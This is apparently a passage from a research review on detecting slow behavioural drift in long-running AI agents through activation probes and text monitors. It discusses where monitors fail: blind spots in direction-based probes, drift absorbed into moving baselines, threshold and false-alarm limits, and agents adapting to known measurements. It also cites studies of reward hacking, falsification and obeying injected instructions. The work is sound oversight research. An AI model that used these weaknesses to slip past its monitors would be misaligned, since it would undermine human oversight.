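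A model can also compute a distinction internally without using it in its answer. *Agent Safety from Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) tested guard models, which label an agent's run as safe or unsafe, on pairs of runs with the same messages and final action. The runs in each pair differed only in the description of the tool the agent used. In one run, the description lacked some information, which made the action unsafe. The guards' outputs ranked the pairs no better than chance, but a direction in their activations ranked up to 94% of them correctly. When the runs differed instead in the description of a tool the agent never used, the direction's accuracy fell to near chance, as it should.

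Text monitors can be more accurate than activation probes. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) compared four probes with two text monitors on responses from Qwen2.5-32B. The probes had AUCs between 0.965 and 0.982, while the text monitors scored 0.995 or more, but the probes needed far less extra computing.

Guan and colleagues also had the monitors score each response while the model was still writing it. The probe that used a rolling average caught 91% of harmful responses and raised false alarms on 1.7% of safe ones. The better text monitor caught 95%, usually earlier than the probe did, but raised false alarms on 5.8%. The probe's lower compute use could matter more in a run of thousands of steps, where rereading the text takes a lot of compute, but the study covered only single responses.

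### The case for detecting slow drift

The argument for detecting slow drift with accumulated activations has five premises:

1. Drift shifts some internal measurement in a consistent direction.
2. The monitor's designers know what to measure in advance, or the monitor can detect a change without knowing.
3. The monitor can tell drift from a legitimate change of task.
4. The monitor has access to activations, and its measurements stay comparable after compactions and model updates.
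5. People can work out what an alarm means and act on it.

An agent may also adapt to a known measurement, which would make that measurement less reliable.

### Evidence that drift shifts activations

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, found a direction in a model's activations that tracks how closely the model keeps to its usual character as an assistant. They asked three open-weight models to play 275 characters, such as a jester or an oracle, and answer the same 240 questions as each one. For each character, they averaged the model's activations over its answers. This direction is the average for the default assistant minus the average for all the characters.

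A model's position on the axis affects its behaviour as well as reflecting it. Pushing activations away from the assistant end made the models more willing to take on other identities. When Lu and colleagues kept activations from falling below a typical level on the axis, harmful responses to role-playing attacks dropped by nearly 60%, with no loss of performance on four benchmarks.

They also followed the models through simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, 100 on each topic. The models moved well away from the assistant end in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. In coding and writing conversations, the models moved only slightly and stayed within the assistant range.

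Ding and colleagues, by contrast, found persona changes early in long coding sessions. The results may not conflict, because Ding and colleagues rated answers to unrelated questions, while Lu and colleagues measured activations during ordinary coding replies. A model's manner could change when it answers personal questions but stay much the same when it writes code.

A model's activations also change when its task changes. In *Get my drift?*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024) studied models that read a document containing a hidden instruction. They recorded the activations for the last token before and after the model read the document, and trained a classifier on the difference. Across six models, the classifier separated documents with hidden instructions from clean ones with an AUC above 0.99, even for kinds of attack not seen in training. They call this "task drift", but the change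 happens within one document, so the result is evidence about detecting a burst rather than gradual drift.

Probes can also detect harmful steps in agent histories. In *Agent MechSuits*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran three small models on 194 command-line tasks, half of them malicious. A probe that read activations at the last token before each action identified harmful steps with 97.3% accuracy on average. It also flagged up to 96.8% of the steps just before a harmful one. The second test seems to have included only steps that led to harm, so it gives no false alarm rate.

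A model's activations can sometimes reveal a problem before its text does. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) reports that activations often revealed reward hacking while the output still looked harmless. In reward hacking, a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored.

The best evidence about gradual change comes from Yan, Yu and colleagues' study of Diplomacy training, where most of the trends found through activations held up in a later test. But training had changed the player's weights. An agent that drifts during a run keeps the same weights, so its drift may show up less strongly in its activations.

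No published study seems to have directly tested whether accumulated activations reveal drift in agents with very long histories. Lu and colleagues measured activations over no more than 15 turns, while Ding and colleagues studied a session of 9,643 steps but measured answers instead of activations. Researchers could combine the two approaches by replaying sessions that long through an open-weight model and accumulating its activations at every step.

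*The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026) tested gradual drift in agents trained by reinforcement learning. Each agent monitored itself by comparing its observations with its world model's predictions. Detection had a sharp threshold, and drift that rose and fell periodically left no usable evidence in the prediction errors. In some fragile environments, the agent failed before it detected the drift. Language-model activations may behave differently, but these results are a reason to test more than one pattern of drift.

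### Finding the right direction

A single direction may not be enough to detect drift, even if drift shifts activations. Jiao and Anderson compared harmful content, such as a request for a weapon, with unsafe tool use, such as making a payment when the user asked only for a review. The directions for the two were nearly at right angles, and a direction that ranked one kind of harm well did worse on the other.

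Training a monitor on several kinds of harm helps mainly with those kinds. Jiao and Anderson built a monitor called TACIT, which reads a model's activations after the model has processed a complete run. They scored it with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for safe and unsafe runs. After training on examples from all six benchmarks, the best version averaged 86.2%, compared with 62.3% for the strongest existing guard. When they left each benchmark in turn out of training and tested TACIT on it, the average was 65.7%, compared with 61.1% for the guard.

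A monitor could avoid choosing a direction by measuring how far the mean vector has moved in any direction, but this makes drift much harder to detect. Suppose drift moves the mean by 4 standard errors in one direction, as in the 10,000-step example, and the activations have 5,000 independent dimensions with equal noise. The monitor measures the shift in each dimension in standard errors, squares it, and adds the squares. In normal runs the total averages 5,000, with a standard deviation of √(2 × 5,000) = 100. Drift raises that average by 4² = 16, which is 0.16 standard deviations.

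The table shows how the chance of detection depends on the information the monitor has. In each row, about 2.3% of normal runs trigger a false alarm.

| What the monitor knows about the drift | Drifting runs caught |
|---|---|
| Its exact direction | 98% |
| It follows one of 100 separate directions | 70% |
| It lies somewhere within 100 dimensions | 19% |
| It lies somewhere within 5,000 dimensions | 3% |

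Drift would have to move the mean by 20 standard errors to add 400, or 4 standard deviations, to the total. That takes 25 times as many steps as moving the mean by 4 standard errors. The exact numbers would differ for real activations, which are correlated and have unequal noise. But checking a list of plausible directions, such as the 240 character traits that Lu and colleagues mapped, is likely to work much better than searching in every direction.

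Other methods that avoid a fixed direction also have problems with slow drift. *Geometry of Divergence* (2026) measures the angle between successive turn-to-turn changes in activations during multi-turn reasoning. The cosine of that angle is near 1 if the changes keep pointing in the same direction. If activations only fluctuate around a fixed level, each change tends to reverse part of the one before, and the cosine averages about −0.5. A drift much smaller than the fluctuations would hardly change that average.

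The statistical model also has to fit the measurements. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) ran CUSUM on 33 features to detect when a language model started making things up. A version that assumed normally distributed features took 41 tokens to raise an alarm, far longer than the theoretical minimum, because the assumption was wrong.

An imperfect probe may still be useful if the monitor follows its scores over time. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues, 2026) used a probe to score models' activations at every token of their written reasoning and predict whether the final answer would be harmful or wrong. It then trained a second classifier on features of the resulting curve, such as its slope, peaks and variability. Where the probe alone had an AUC below 70%, these features always improved the result, by an average of 21.7 percentage points.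 Some of that gain may come from the second classifier's extra training.

They also found that a running mean became less responsive as the reasoning grew longer. Scores for single tokens were unstable, changing by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next on a scale from 0 to 1. A separate mean for every 100 steps would be steadier than single-token scores and would not lose responsiveness as the run continued.

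### Drift and legitimate changes of task

If a user asks a coding agent to stop debugging and write a sympathetic reply to an upset customer, the agent's activations will probably shift a great deal, even though it is doing what the user asked.

Lu and colleagues found that the latest user message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in a model's position on the Assistant Axis, which measures how close its activations are to its usual assistant persona. The message explained only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. The position therefore reflects the current request more than gradual change. Distance from the assistant persona is also an imperfect sign of harm. A model playing an angel was about as far from that persona as one playing a demon, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

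The overall distance from baseline would be even more sensitive to the topic. In ordinary chats, the directions that distinguish characters accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations. Lu and colleagues think the rest probably reflects the content and wording of the replies.

Abdelnabi and colleagues avoid part of the problem by trusting the user. Their method compares activations with those for the user's request, so only instructions from outside documents count as drift. They suggest treating each turn of a conversation separately, which would make each new user request the reference for the next comparison. But as with any moving baseline, drift that has already built up would become part of the reference. This approach also doesn't cover an agent that moves between parts of an approved task without a new request.

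*From Admission to Invariants* (2026) simulated agents whose choice of tools, delegation of work or context changed gradually over 1,000 steps without breaking any rule. Deviation from a frozen baseline kept growing and ended between 0.23 and 0.39, while a comparison detector lost its signal for tools and context as drifted behaviour entered its reference data. However, a frozen baseline would also keep registering a change that the user had approved. The simulations tracked behaviour, but a frozen baseline of activations would have the same problem.

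The monitor could use the text to choose a baseline. *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* (2026) estimates the risk of a model's next action from signs of reward hacking in its activations, its uncertainty, and the decision it faces. To detect slow drift, a monitor could label each step as debugging, testing or writing, subtract the normal mean for that kind of work, and add up what is left over time. If those means are accurate, the subtraction preserves all of the signal from changes within each kind of work.

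But the monitor would miss a change in how much of each kind of work the agent does. An agent that starts with a login bug and gradually spends more time on database queries could look normal at every step, because each step resembles ordinary database work. To catch this, the monitor would also need to track the amount of each kind of work and compare it with the user's request and later approvals. The Role–Goal–Evidence record in *Beyond Suspicious Steps* could support that comparison, since it defines the authorised task separately from the agent's behaviour.

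### Access, compactions and model updates

A customer who cannot see an agent's activations can run the agent's transcript through an open-weight model and read that model's activations instead. *AgentDecept* (2026) did this with runs by Gemini, using GLM-4.7-Flash as the reader, and its probe for falsification reached an AUC of 0.979. This method takes more compute than reusing the agent's own activations, because a second model has to process the text. If the history exceeds the reader's context window, the monitor would also have to process it in pieces and combine the results.

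After compaction, the model reads a summary instead of the original text, so its activations can change even when the agent's behaviour stays the same. Ding and colleagues found that compaction hardly changed the persona in written answers, but the activations behind those answers may still have changed.

One remedy would be to measure activations at a fixed piece of text. Abdelnabi and colleagues added a prompt asking the model to list the requests it was about to carry out, and read the activations just before it answered. Before and after each compaction, a monitor could add the same prompt to a disposable copy of the agent's context, like those Ding and colleagues questioned. The measurements would still depend on the rest of the context, but the final words would be identical.

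Model updates can move the direction a probe relies on. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), probes for Qwen2.5-3B lost about 8 to 10 percentage points of AUC after small fine-tuning updates that taught the model to refuse harmful requests. Storing the original model at lower precision had much less effect. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) found that retraining probes on the updated model's activations recovered most of the lost performance; the model still represented the property the probes detected, but in a slightly different direction.

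Some larger updates do less damage. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) examined whether alarm thresholds still worked after an update. Replacing the base version of Qwen2.5-7B with the instruction-tuned version changed the false alarm rate at the old threshold by less than a factor of two.

A running statistic would also accumulate any small shift caused by a model update, so the monitor would have to start a new mean after the update and compare it with a new baseline. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* also tests whether measurements become more portable when each activation is described by its similarity to the activations for a fixed set of example texts. After an update, the new model can process the same texts again to produce new reference activations.

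Switching to a different model is harder still. Şenol developed a CUSUM rule on GPT-4o-mini's answers and applied it unchanged to two other models. It detected 6 of 18 drifting conversations with Llama 3 70B and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B. That rule used the models' answers, which at least have the same form across models, whereas activations from two models may not even have the same number of dimensions.

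### From a shifted average to a useful alarm

A measurement can rank cases well and still produce a poor alarm. Gao tested monitors that predicted whether an agent would obey a malicious instruction in a tool result it had just received. One monitor used the mean activation over the whole request and had an AUC of 0.92. But at the threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed.

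These results are compatible because AUC covers every threshold, while a strict alarm depends only on the highest scores. If a few harmless cases score above all the harmful ones, AUC barely drops, but a threshold strict enough to exclude them catches no harmful cases. In a milder example, the falsification probe in *AgentDecept* caught 56.8% of the runs with falsification at a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% at a threshold that flagged 1%.

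Both of those false alarm rates are per turn, and the rate for a whole run would be higher. Gao calculates that a 5% false alarm rate per check becomes a 40% chance of at least one false alarm over ten independent checks. A monitor for long runs therefore needs a threshold for the whole run, which it has to learn from complete normal runs.

If the monitor sets its threshold at the highest score among *m* independent normal runs, it needs at least 59 runs for 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is at most 5%. If more than 5% of normal runs would exceed some level, the chance that none of the *m* runs does so is less than 0.95ᵐ, which first falls below 5% at *m* = 59. A 1% rate would take 299 runs. For slow drift, each run would have to be thousands of steps long, and somebody would have to verify that it was free of drift.

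A threshold set from enough runs can still miss the intended false alarm rate if new tasks differ from the old ones. Two of Gao's monitors had thresholds set for 10% false alarms but produced 18.7% and 20.0% on the test cases. In another test, on web tasks, Gao had only 23 independent normal cases and set no threshold.

When a mean vector triggers an alarm, a reviewer also needs to know what the agent is doing differently, and can't learn that from "the average moved by 4 standard errors". Projecting the shift onto named directions could help, for example by showing that the agent has become less cautious. In a related approach, *GAVEL* (2026) trains a classifier to recognise named concepts in activations. People then write safety rules that combine these concepts, so an alarm can refer to the rule that caused it.

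The reviewer would still have to find what changed in the agent's work. Averaging the activations separately over every 100 steps would show where to start in the log, but the steps there may all look ordinary. Comparing statistics on the agent's actions before and after the shift, such as the share of edits followed by a test run, would be more useful than looking for one bad action.

A language model could do some of this checking. Kramár and colleagues used their probe's score to decide the clear cases and sent only the uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This made fewer errors than using Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the uncertainty in the error rates was large. To detect slow drift, the language model would need the running totals as well as the latest steps. Otherwise it would have no more evidence of a trend than any other monitor reading a short window.

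Some responses to an alarm act on the model directly. Luo and colleagues altered the agent's activations whenever their probe flagged a step, which reduced the success rate of attacks by 72.6% on average. Lu and colleagues' limit on the Assistant Axis works similarly. But with such responses, a false alarm would alter the behaviour of an agent that was working normally.

Instead of stopping the agent, a monitor could remind it how it is meant to behave. Ding and colleagues inserted one short exchange that restated the assistant's identity and showed the expected style of answer. This restored the original manner in nearly all the models they tested, although results with control messages suggest that the interruption itself caused part of the effect. An unnecessary reminder does little harm, so a monitor could send one on weaker evidence than it would need to stop the agent.
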